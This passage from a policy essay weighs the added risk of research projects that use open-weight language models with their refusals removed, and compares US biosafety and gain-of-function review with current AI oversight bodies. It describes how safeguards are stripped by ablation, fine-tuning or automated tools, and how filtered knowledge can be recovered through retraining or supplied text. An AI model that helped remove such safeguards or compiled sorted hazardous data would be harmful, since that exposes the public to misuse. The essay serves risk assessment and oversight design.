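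Lin and colleagues had earlier examined 229 such projects by hand. They judged only 14 malicious, or 6%, and thought most of the 229 had benign purposes. Eleven of the 14 were for role-play and three for storytelling that the study classed as "not safe for work", a label it used for sexual material and for a project imitating Hitler. Part of the difference may come from the growth in hacking tools since then, and part from the labelling. Neither percentage measures how much the projects are used. The 1,643 projects had about seven "stars" each on average, a rough sign of interest from other programmers, so many probably have few users besides their makers.

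A reviewer can conclude from this that people who want a de-aligned model can get one. The evidence is far too limited to quantify the resulting harm, and citing millions of downloads in a proposal doesn't show that H₀ is large.

### The argument that one more model changes nothing

A team may say that its model adds no risk because thousands like it are already public. In the formula, this means that H₁ equals H₀, so the added risk is zero even if the team is careless and P is high. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept the underlying logic in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, writing that a new open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

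The argument that a project adds little risk because such models are already widespread is close to right for small models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sokhansanj found that the most common size was about 8 billion, with roughly 1,750 examples. Many of these are compressed and ready to run on a laptop. Someone who broke into a university's system to steal an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed would gain little, since they could have downloaded an equivalent in a few minutes.

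A team can extend the argument to models that have no public de-aligned version yet. An automated tool can convert a model in minutes, according to NPR, and one producer in the 10a Labs data covered 72 families of models in 79 days. If somebody else would publish a de-aligned version within a few weeks anyway, a leak from the project adds only the harm done in those weeks. This reasoning is fair for popular models of modest size, but it depends on predicting that someone else will publish soon. The team should support that prediction by showing how quickly similar models acquired public de-aligned versions.

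The argument is weaker where the project's version would be easier to use than what is already public. Kapoor and colleagues found that image generators added considerable marginal risk of fake intimate images, even though photo-editing software had long been able to produce them, because a model adapted to the purpose let people with no skill make them. Similarly, 10a Labs found that the number of applications grew as de-aligned models became easier to install, and that this growth began before the late-2025 surge in new models. A team that keeps a model in an awkward research format therefore adds less risk than one that prepares a convenient package, even if the two models are identical.

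Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable. If twenty teams each release something slightly more useful than the last, and each compares its work with what was public the day before, none of them will appear to have added much. This concern applies mostly to work that is released or leaked, so it is a weaker objection to a project that keeps its model private and then deletes it. A reviewer can guard against the problem by also comparing the project with what was public a year earlier.

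### Why the argument is weaker for capable models

Publicly available de-aligned models are a poor guide to the risk added by a much more capable model that isn't among them. Sokhansanj found that removing refusals worked about as well on small models as on large ones, and that some 14-billion-parameter models complied as often as 70-billion-parameter ones. But a large model's answers are more likely to be correct.

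In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured compliance using 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They measured knowledge using nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related facts that are mostly harmless in themselves, so that refusals would not distort the result. They multiplied the two rates to get a score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

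In biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but with their refusals removed they complied with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed their accuracy on knowledge questions, which was higher in larger models, rising from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. If both complied 95% of the time, their scores (compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a test with the safeguards on would have missed almost all of this difference.

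The difference in knowledge is probably larger than those two scores suggest. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest model may therefore have scored 55% with very little knowledge of biology, but a score of 85% requires a good deal.

The study covers only two families of models, and newer models have overtaken both. Its scores could be too high, because a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on harmless ones. They could also be too low, because the datasets are small and may not fully reveal what a model can do, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. The finding that the gap widens with model size is more reliable than any individual score.

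Large de-aligned models are also harder to reproduce than small ones. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't ablate the 405-billion-parameter model with eight high-end processors and their own software, so they fine-tuned a compressed version instead. Tse and colleagues point out that running or modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. But once a skilled team removes a model's safeguards and releases the result, ordinary users no longer have to do that work. If a research group removed the refusals of a very large new model, a leak would have the same effect.

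The cost of running such a model still lowers H₁ somewhat, because most people could not run a copy at home. But they could rent computers, and compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware usually follow. The *International AI Safety Report*, as cited by NPR, says open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a reviewer should be least willing to accept the "already public" argument for the most capable open models.

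### Models trained without hazardous material

Removing refusals exposes information a model has already learned but adds none. Removing them should therefore be much safer if the model never learned the dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, though they tested retraining, not refusal ablation. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data for some.

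The strictest version of their filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. Another version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep documents that matched the list but were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

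The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. None of these models had been trained to refuse, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens when someone removes a filtered model's refusals. But because retraining on the missing subject did so little, suppressing refusals is unlikely to do more.

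This suggests that some classifier projects could more safely generate training data with a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which filtering can remove, from general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, which it does not reliably remove. A filtered model might therefore write text that reads like dangerous instructions but lacks the facts that would make them work. Such text could still help train a classifier, since the examples may not need to be technically correct. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, and their models are small and not trained to follow instructions, so a team would have to find or train a more suitable filtered model.

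Filtering also stops protecting once someone supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. Further safeguards, added after training, made the models worse at using such text, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text. Leaking a model together with a collection of accurate technical text could therefore do more harm than leaking either alone. If a project stores them in the same place, the reviewer should estimate the risk that both leak at once.

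### Expert corrections and sorted datasets

A project's data can add risk even if its model adds none. Suppose a team uses a small public de-aligned model to write answers about a dangerous technical process. Many of the answers will be wrong, and a novice could not tell which. If a specialist then marks the correct answers, fixes the wrong ones or explains why they would fail, the data will contain expert judgement that the public model could not provide. Labelling each answer only as "harmful" or "harmless" reveals far less and is usually enough to train a classifier.

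The cost of good technical data gives some indication of its value to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that getting such data may be the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model, since a person who can run 100 training steps can easily run thousands more. The question sets and related documents they used cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material was meant to be fairly harmless. Nobody knows how much expert effort it would take to assemble a dangerous collection, or how well a model would learn from it. But a project that pays experts to correct dangerous answers may be assembling such a collection for an attacker.

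Sorting documents can add risk even when they are all already public. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter removed, although the material came from existing training data. A sorted collection saves an attacker the work of finding the relevant few percent among hundreds of millions of documents. Classifier projects routinely sort their data by type of harm, and some, such as BingoGuard, also sort it by severity, which puts the most actionable answers in one place.

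People reuse data of this kind. Lin and colleagues identified 398 toxic datasets and traced 454 uncensored models to training on toxic data. Uncensored models had generated at least 11 of the toxic datasets. The datasets that developers named were each used to train about five models on average, though that figure also includes ordinary datasets. If a harmful dataset leaks, people may therefore use it to train more de-aligned models as well as read it directly.

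These numbers also support applying the "already public" argument to common kinds of abuse. With hundreds of toxic datasets in circulation, another collection of insults or sexual stories probably adds little risk, unless it concerns real people or includes new ways of avoiding moderation. Data is most concerning in technical fields, where accurate answers are scarce and a specialist has improved them.

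### Making the estimate

To estimate how much risk its model adds, a team can adapt the method that Dombrowski and colleagues used, running the same tests of knowledge and compliance on its own de-aligned model and on the best comparable public one. The knowledge test should leave out questions that a model can answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that three other models could all answer this way, which left 868 biology questions.

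If the two models score about the same, the difference between H₁ and H₀ is probably small for that subject. If the project's model is clearly better, the team can no longer defend the project by pointing to the models already available to the public. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model uses software tools or works through a long task, so a team whose model is built for such work should compare those abilities as well.

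The comparison has to include any changes the project makes. A small model that the team has fine-tuned on specialist data is no longer equivalent to the public version, even though it has the same name and size. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a model's training data, training method or access to tools changes materially, and the same rule makes sense for a project that keeps improving its generator.

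To estimate how much risk the data adds, a specialist who isn't on the team could take a random sample of the most serious answers and spend a fixed time looking for the same content in public sources. The specialist would record how much they found, how long it took, and whether the project's version was more accurate or better organised. Data they found quickly and in the same form adds little risk, but an answer that took them an afternoon to piece together could save a novice much more time than that.

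P is the hardest term to estimate, since none of these studies measures how often research groups lose control of a model or a dataset. A reviewer should ask for a range and the reasons for it, such as how many people will have access and whether the machines are connected to the internet. When the difference between H₁ and H₀ is close to zero, uncertainty about P hardly matters, because even a leak that was sure to happen would change little. When the difference could be very large, a claim that P is "low" isn't enough, because one in a hundred and one in ten thousand could both be called low, yet the first gives a hundred times the added risk.

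## What biosafety review does and which parts carry over

A team that estimates its own added risk has reason to hope for a low figure, so someone outside the team should check the estimate. Biologists have worked under such checks for about fifty years, because research on dangerous organisms can protect people but can also harm them if an organism escapes or someone misuses the results. Parts of their system could carry over to projects that use de-aligned models, but others work only because a pathogen is a physical thing that someone has to obtain and keep alive.

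### How a laboratory gets approval

The main US rules for work with genetically modified organisms come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. An institution that does such work with NIH support must have an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a local panel that reviews experiments and decides what precautions they need.

The committee uses two four-step scales. Risk groups rank organisms by the danger they pose to people, from group 1, which doesn't make healthy adults ill, to group 4, which causes serious disease that doctors usually can't treat. Biosafety levels rank laboratories, from an ordinary bench at level 1 to a sealed facility at level 4. A committee normally starts from the organism's risk group, then adjusts the biosafety level to suit the planned work. The adjustment can be difficult, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) on new rules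 asks whether risk groups remain a useful baseline once scientists modify an organism.

The committee's work continues after approval. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules, institutions have thirty days to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations. They must immediately report any obvious exposure at biosafety level 2 and any possible exposure at levels 3 and 4. A committee also needs NIH's permission to let any project move to a lower level of containment.

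Some experiments go through a second review, which covers deliberate misuse and accidents that could spread far beyond the laboratory. Reviewers compare the proposal with a list of worrying outcomes, such as making a virus resistant to drugs. If the proposal matches one, the scientists write a plan to reduce the risk, and the case goes to the funder or a government panel. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the US health department generally assesses the pathogen, the experiment and the proposed precautions. If the precautions can't reduce the risk enough, the department's agencies can decline to fund the work.

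NIH proposed new rules for local committees in August 2026. They would cover more research but make approval quicker for low-risk work.

| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with artificially made or combined DNA and RNA | All laboratory biomedical research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, but not plants |
| Who approves it | The committee as a whole | One member or a few members may approve listed types of low-risk work |
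| Lowering containment | NIH approves every request | NIH approves first requests for risk groups 3 and 4, and the committee decides the rest |
| Incidents | Institutions report all significant ones to NIH | Institutions report the serious ones to NIH and handle the others themselves |
| Public access to incident reports | On request, under freedom of information law | Institutions post every report online |

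Experiments with well-studied cell lines or with unmodified organisms from risk group 2 would qualify for the quicker approval. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the draft was still under consideration in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes.

### From recombinant DNA to gain-of-function research

NIH wrote its first guidelines in the 1970s, when scientists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Those guidelines are mainly about accidents. Rules about misuse came much later, after scientists announced in 2011 that they had made a bird flu virus able to pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* links the resulting dispute to a set of new federal policies.

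The government issued a policy on dual-use biology in 2012 and gave research institutions their own duties under it in 2014. That year, the Obama administration also paused funding for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Reason (2025) recounts that the first Trump administration allowed funding to resume in 2017, provided that a health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. Critics complained throughout that these policies failed to restrict the most dangerous work.

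In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the dual-use and gain-of-function rules in one policy. The policy required special review for more studies than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not publish details of the risky research it evaluated.

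A year later, on 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH also told grantees that it would terminate funding for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others until a new policy was in place.

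Frequent changes to the definition of gain-of-function research have made the rules hard to follow. Gounder, in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts six rewrites in thirteen years.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The latest rewrite is in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It has two main parts, one on dangerous gain-of-function research and one on research abroad. The first part names seven outcomes:

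1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting a useful immune response to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
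7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, and some scientists fear they could threaten all life on Earth.

Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of it, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". News reports often leave out this second condition and describe the outcomes as seven banned kinds of research. Such consequences can include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, serious losses to farming or trade, or an information hazard, which is knowledge that could help someone cause harm. An experiment that makes a harmless laboratory microbe more stable would therefore probably remain eligible for funding.

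Earlier policies on misuse applied to a limited list of pathogens. The new government-wide policy covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin capable of causing harm. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move to rules based on the possible consequences of the research.

The policy also has a category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes but might not. Agencies may fund this work once an outside review has established that it doesn't meet the definition of the banned research.

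The rules for research abroad are simpler. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or by people or institutions of concern outside the United States. In other foreign countries, if research could threaten health or security and local oversight is inadequate, an agency must assess the risk before funding the work.

### How review works under the July policy

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the research is dangerous or potentially dangerous under these definitions. A named official at the institution certifies the application. If the research may meet either definition, the scientist prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a group of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

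If an agency is considering the project, the scientist and the review entity write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The plan must also include safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on access to laboratories and materials, and early notice to journals.

The case next goes to a single national review board, whose members are to include experts in microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, or within 30 days for urgent work on national security or a declared emergency. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. This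 is only partly true, because federal agencies set up the board, officials can sit on it, and the agency that would pay for the research still makes the final decision.

Once the project is funded, the local review entity checks at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan. If the research may have become dangerous under the definition, the scientists must stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The national board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their research is not of concern.

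An institution or scientist who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. They can face the same penalties for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that they didn't expect. A violation by one grant recipient may also count as a violation by the institution.

The ban applies to federal funding, but institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report dangerous and potentially dangerous research paid for by others. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to use equivalent oversight, and are warned that not doing so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding. A ban that covered everyone would need an act of Congress.

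### Whether the policy covers computational work

The U.S. Government's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came from such work. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls this group an oversight body, but the policy gives it no power to approve or stop a project.

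A team that uses a de-aligned model to write text about pathogens is therefore normally outside the ban, however accurate the text is. The ban could apply if the team then altered an organism in a laboratory to test whether the model's instructions worked. A biology department with federal money may still have to check a purely computational project against the definitions, because it must check all its life sciences research.

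### Guidance and suspended projects

Much about the policy will depend on guidance from the agencies. They had 90 days, until October, to set up the national review board and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue their own guidance, so some of it may not be due until January 2027.

NIH published guidance on 13 November for a separate policy on buying synthetic DNA. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for agency guidance on the July policy.

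NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects will stay on hold until both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. According to Huxiu, NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the others studied antibodies and didn't use pathogens directly.

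### Does vague wording discourage useful research?

Critics of the policy object most to its wording. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity, said the "error bars" for implementing this one range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the same reporters that the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

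The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. The text supports this complaint. It doesn't define the "substantial risk" that makes research dangerous. It allows potentially dangerous research after review, but states that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for carrying out such research. A footnote tells reviewers to weigh medical benefits against possible harm, but the definition has no exception for beneficial work.

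With penalties this severe, a cautious university may tell its scientists to avoid anything near the boundary. Allen Segal of ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats disease.

Supporters answer that the earlier rules were too weak. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presents the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and as part of a promise of strong and transparent oversight. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. Its wording is broad because a narrow list can't cover a pathogen that nobody thought to include.

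The critics have the stronger argument about wording, even if the supporters are right that some experiments should never take place. The suspended tuberculosis and antibody projects show how widely an agency may apply a broad definition while it waits for guidance. NIH suspended most of these projects under the 2025 order, so they don't show how the new review board will decide cases.

### Accidents, delays and costs

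The suspended projects also give some idea of how long the delay could be. NIH halted dozens of studies by July 2025, and projects flagged as potentially dangerous were still on hold in late November 2026. That is much longer than the 90 days allowed for the board's review, though a new system may be slower at first. The 90 days also exclude the time scientists and their institution need to prepare the assessment and the plan.

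Review's effect on accidents is harder to measure. Incident reports record what went wrong, but not how many accidents a committee prevented by asking for a safer procedure. Outsiders also have trouble examining the system. GAO found that the health department doesn't always share key information about its risk reviews with the public, and the U.S. Government policy includes no estimate of how many accidents it will prevent or how much institutions will spend on compliance.

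Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), argued that before the government adds another committee, people need to know what gap it fills. Likewise, a reviewer who wants to borrow a procedure from biology for an AI project should be able to explain what it would prevent when the hazard is a file.

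### Matching the review to the risk

Matching the level of review to the risk carries over well. In biology, one person may soon be able to approve routine experiments, while the most dangerous go to a national board. A single reviewer could approve a project that generates insults using a small model with its refusals removed, if an equally capable model is already public. A full committee should review a project that generates technical answers about weapons. If that project's model is also clearly more capable than the best public one, the funder should have to approve the project too.

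A biosafety committee considers both the organism and what scientists will do to it, and a committee for AI projects would need to do the same with models. A small public model might move from the lowest tier to a higher one once a team had trained it on expert corrections.

NIH's proposal for lowering containment could also work for AI research. NIH would rule on the first request to handle a dangerous organism at a lower containment level, and local committees could then follow that ruling. A funder could likewise rule on the first request to relax a precaution, such as keeping a capable model off the internet, and leave similar requests to local reviewers. This would give inexperienced committees earlier decisions to follow.

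### Review before the work starts

Early review matters at least as much for models as for pathogens, because nobody can recall a model file once others have copied it. But review is much harder to enforce for models. A biologist who wants to modify a virus usually has to order materials and use a suitable laboratory, and at each step someone may notice that the committee hasn't approved the work. A computer scientist can download a model and remove its refusals in minutes without going through a supplier or laboratory.

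An institution therefore has to make review a condition of something it controls, such as grant money or access to powerful computers. Neither condition would stop a determined researcher, since a small model runs on a laptop, but both would catch teams that hadn't thought about review. Random checks would also help. A university could copy the audit of scientists who declare no risk by examining a sample of AI projects whose teams say they don't use a de-aligned model.

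The problem Gronvall raises, that scientists can't foresee their results, is less serious for AI teams than for biologists because an AI team can test a model's knowledge before generating any harmful training data. The team can test again after each round of training and stop if the model has improved more than expected. The July policy's duty to halt and notify within 24 hours would suit such a project if the team and the reviewer agree in advance on the score at which work must stop.

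### Responsibility and the written plan

Both systems need named people responsible for particular decisions. Under the July policy, a scientist signs the initial statement, an official certifies it, and a separate group checks the work every year. An AI project can divide duties the same way with little change. But a researcher who works alone can't independently check their own work, so they would need an outsider to do at least the annual check.

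The risk mitigation plan is also useful, especially because it includes changes to the experiment. A classifier project, for example, might use a less capable model, generate only prompts, or drop the most actionable answers. These changes reduce the possible harm even if every later precaution fails. Several safeguards in the U.S. Government policy, including cybersecurity and controls on sharing technology, are already about information and apply to a model almost as written.

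### Containing a file

Physical containment carries over poorly to AI models. Air filters and protective suits keep an organism away from people, and a thief who can't keep a stolen sample alive can do little with it. A copied model works as well as the original, which stays in place, so the team may never discover the theft. A laboratory may discover an accident when a worker falls ill, but incident reporting for a model depends on records of who used the files and where they were copied.

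In one way, though, a model is easier to contain than a virus. A virus can spread from a single accidental infection, whereas a leaked model does nothing until somebody uses it. The worst laboratory leak could therefore be far worse than the leak of an ordinary de-aligned model, which is another reason not to apply the strictest laboratory rules to every classifier project.

### Lists of dangerous models

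Biologists can list dangerous pathogens because new ones appear fairly slowly, but even so, the government no longer bases dual-use review on its list. A list of de-aligned models would go out of date within days because people constantly publish new ones and anyone can modify or rename a listed model.

The problem with the July policy is that it replaced the list with words such as "substantial" and "significant", which two careful reviewers could apply quite differently. Reviewers of AI projects may be able to avoid both problems by basing the decision on how the project's model compares with the best public one in tests, and on whether experts will correct its answers. A team could then work out how the rules apply to its project before submitting it, which many biologists can't do under the July policy.

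### Screening DNA, and the limits of funding rules

Control over scarce materials is the other part of biosafety that depends on physical things. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check whether an order matches part of a dangerous pathogen. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on this screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the policy works and whom it does not cover.

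Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Federal experts will test the screening systems, and a buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years. NIH has told its grantees to comply by 13 July 2027 for DNA orders and by 11 October 2027 for machines that make DNA in a laboratory.

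The policy doesn't bind private companies, individuals or privately funded laboratories. Suppliers that also serve customers bound by the policy may choose to screen every order, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to cover every supplier that sells to US or foreign customers, and bills on the subject are before both chambers. Until one passes, a future administration could also revise the policy, because it isn't a law.

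The oversight gap is even larger for research that uses de-aligned models. A DNA company can examine the orders it receives, but someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to state a purpose, and nobody can check what they later ask it. A DNA-making machine must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The nearest equivalent in a language model is its refusal behaviour, which these projects remove.

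Funding rules can still affect research that the funder doesn't pay for. In a law paper on the 2025 order, Bloomfield describes how the White House is trying to use NIH's $48 billion annual budget to influence even research that scientists pay for themselves. NIH's draft biosafety rules would similarly cover all biohazard research at any institution that takes NIH money. A funder of AI research could likewise require any university that takes its grants to review every project that uses a de-aligned model, whoever pays for it.

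Such a grant condition would not affect independent researchers, or companies that build classifiers with their own money. This is a serious weakness in biology, because a single unregulated laboratory could start an outbreak. It matters much less for small de-aligned models, which are already easy to get. It matters most when a private team removes the refusals of a very capable model, because a leak could do as much harm as one from a university.

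## Who can review or forbid such a project today

No authority reviews every project that uses a model with its refusals removed. Several bodies could review some of these projects, and licences and criminal law prohibit particular acts, but many teams can start work without asking anyone for permission. Biosafety committees would normally review a project only if it also involved handling organisms or other biological hazards.

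| Body | What it covers | When it acts | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Risks to people who take part in a study | Before the team collects data from them | Can block that part of the research |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Risks to society from research that certain grant programmes fund | Before the programme releases the money | Can advise the programme not to fund the project |
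| Company safety committee | Whatever the company assigns to it | Whenever the company chooses | Can stop internal work if management backs it |
| Government AI institute | Mainly the most capable models | Mostly before a developer releases a model | Nothing, for a project of this kind |
| Research funder | Projects it pays for | At application and in progress reports | Can refuse or withdraw money |

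### University ethics boards

A university ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, protects people who take part in research. A project that generates text with a model and trains a classifier on it usually has no participants, so the board has nothing to review. *DACE* (2026), a paper on safety training for language models, explains that it had no board approval because the work involved no human subjects or crowdsourcing.

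US rules also tell boards to ignore the long-term effects of applying a study's results, so a board that did receive a classifier project would have to set aside the project's main risk. *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, from PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, questions whether such a framework still suits AI research.

Part of a project can still need the board's approval. If a team studies how annotators react to harmful text, or uses private conversations that identify real people, the board can set conditions on that work. A funder shouldn't mistake approval of that work for approval of the de-aligned model, which the board may never have discussed.

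Companies and non-profits often have no review board, according to experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). One of these experts, a policy manager at a non-profit, gets around this by funding student fellowships at universities, which already have ethical oversight. That works for research on people, but a classifier project would lack oversight there too.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

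Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to consider the harms that ethics boards leave out. A participating grant programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund, then withholds the money until the review is complete.

Applicants write a statement about the risks their research poses to society and what they will do about them. At least two panel members from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its comments. *ESR* (2021), an evaluation of the first year, reports that early applicants tended to argue that a harm was unlikely instead of trying to reduce it. The organisers therefore began to require specific countermeasures.

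In that first year the panel reviewed 41 grants, six large and 35 small. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a response, and three small projects went through more than one round. It eventually supported every project.

The organisers surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. All 23 were willing to go through the review again. This surprised Michael Bernstein, one of the founders, who had expected complaints about red tape, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. Of those who replied, 58% thought the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%, according to Stanford CASBS, a research centre at the university).

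This is fair evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review, but it doesn't show that the review prevented any harm. The organisers had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied because the programme included an ethics review.

By November 2024 the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in funding. Those figures come from a letter that the scheme's organisers and the university's AI institute sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%, so the panel has a lot of experience with dual-use research.

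In one early case, researchers building AI for remote sensing acknowledged that authoritarian states could use it for surveillance, but argued that the project added little risk because such states could already train similar models. Classifier teams make the same argument. Panel members objected that it assumed misusers would prefer the alternatives, and that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it. They let the project proceed without requiring a reply. A panel reviewing a de-aligned model could ask for test results to support a claim that the model adds little risk.

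In a later case, a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use its tool to find poisons. The team offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. After consulting policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the team concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help. Stanford's reviewers then developed a framework for addressing AI misuse in biomedical research. According to Hadly, it includes ways to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

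The panel itself can't stop a project. If it decides that no feasible precaution is enough, it explains why to the researchers and informs the funder. It doesn't review teams that have no grant from a participating programme.

### Funders, company committees and government institutes

Other funders have reviewed ethics on a much larger scale. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme until 2020, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics check. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes how applicants filled in a checklist, two or more independent experts screened the proposals that needed it, and the most serious cases got a fuller assessment. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* recommends a similar assessment for every call for AI research proposals. Such a system would catch a classifier project only if the checklist asked about de-aligned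 models, since many applicants wouldn't think to mention them.

A company's safety committee may have more practical power than a university's, because the company controls the staff, the computers and often the model. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the committee uses that power. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that nobody outside can verify whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its framework. Leading developers' frameworks also focus on the most dangerous capabilities, so a project that uses a small public model may not trigger any of their rules.

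Government AI institutes test models but don't license research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their models tested, according to CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary scheme in which the largest US developers submit new models for a safety check before release. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the scheme exempts open-source models. It therefore doesn't cover the models that classifier teams modify.

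### Model licences

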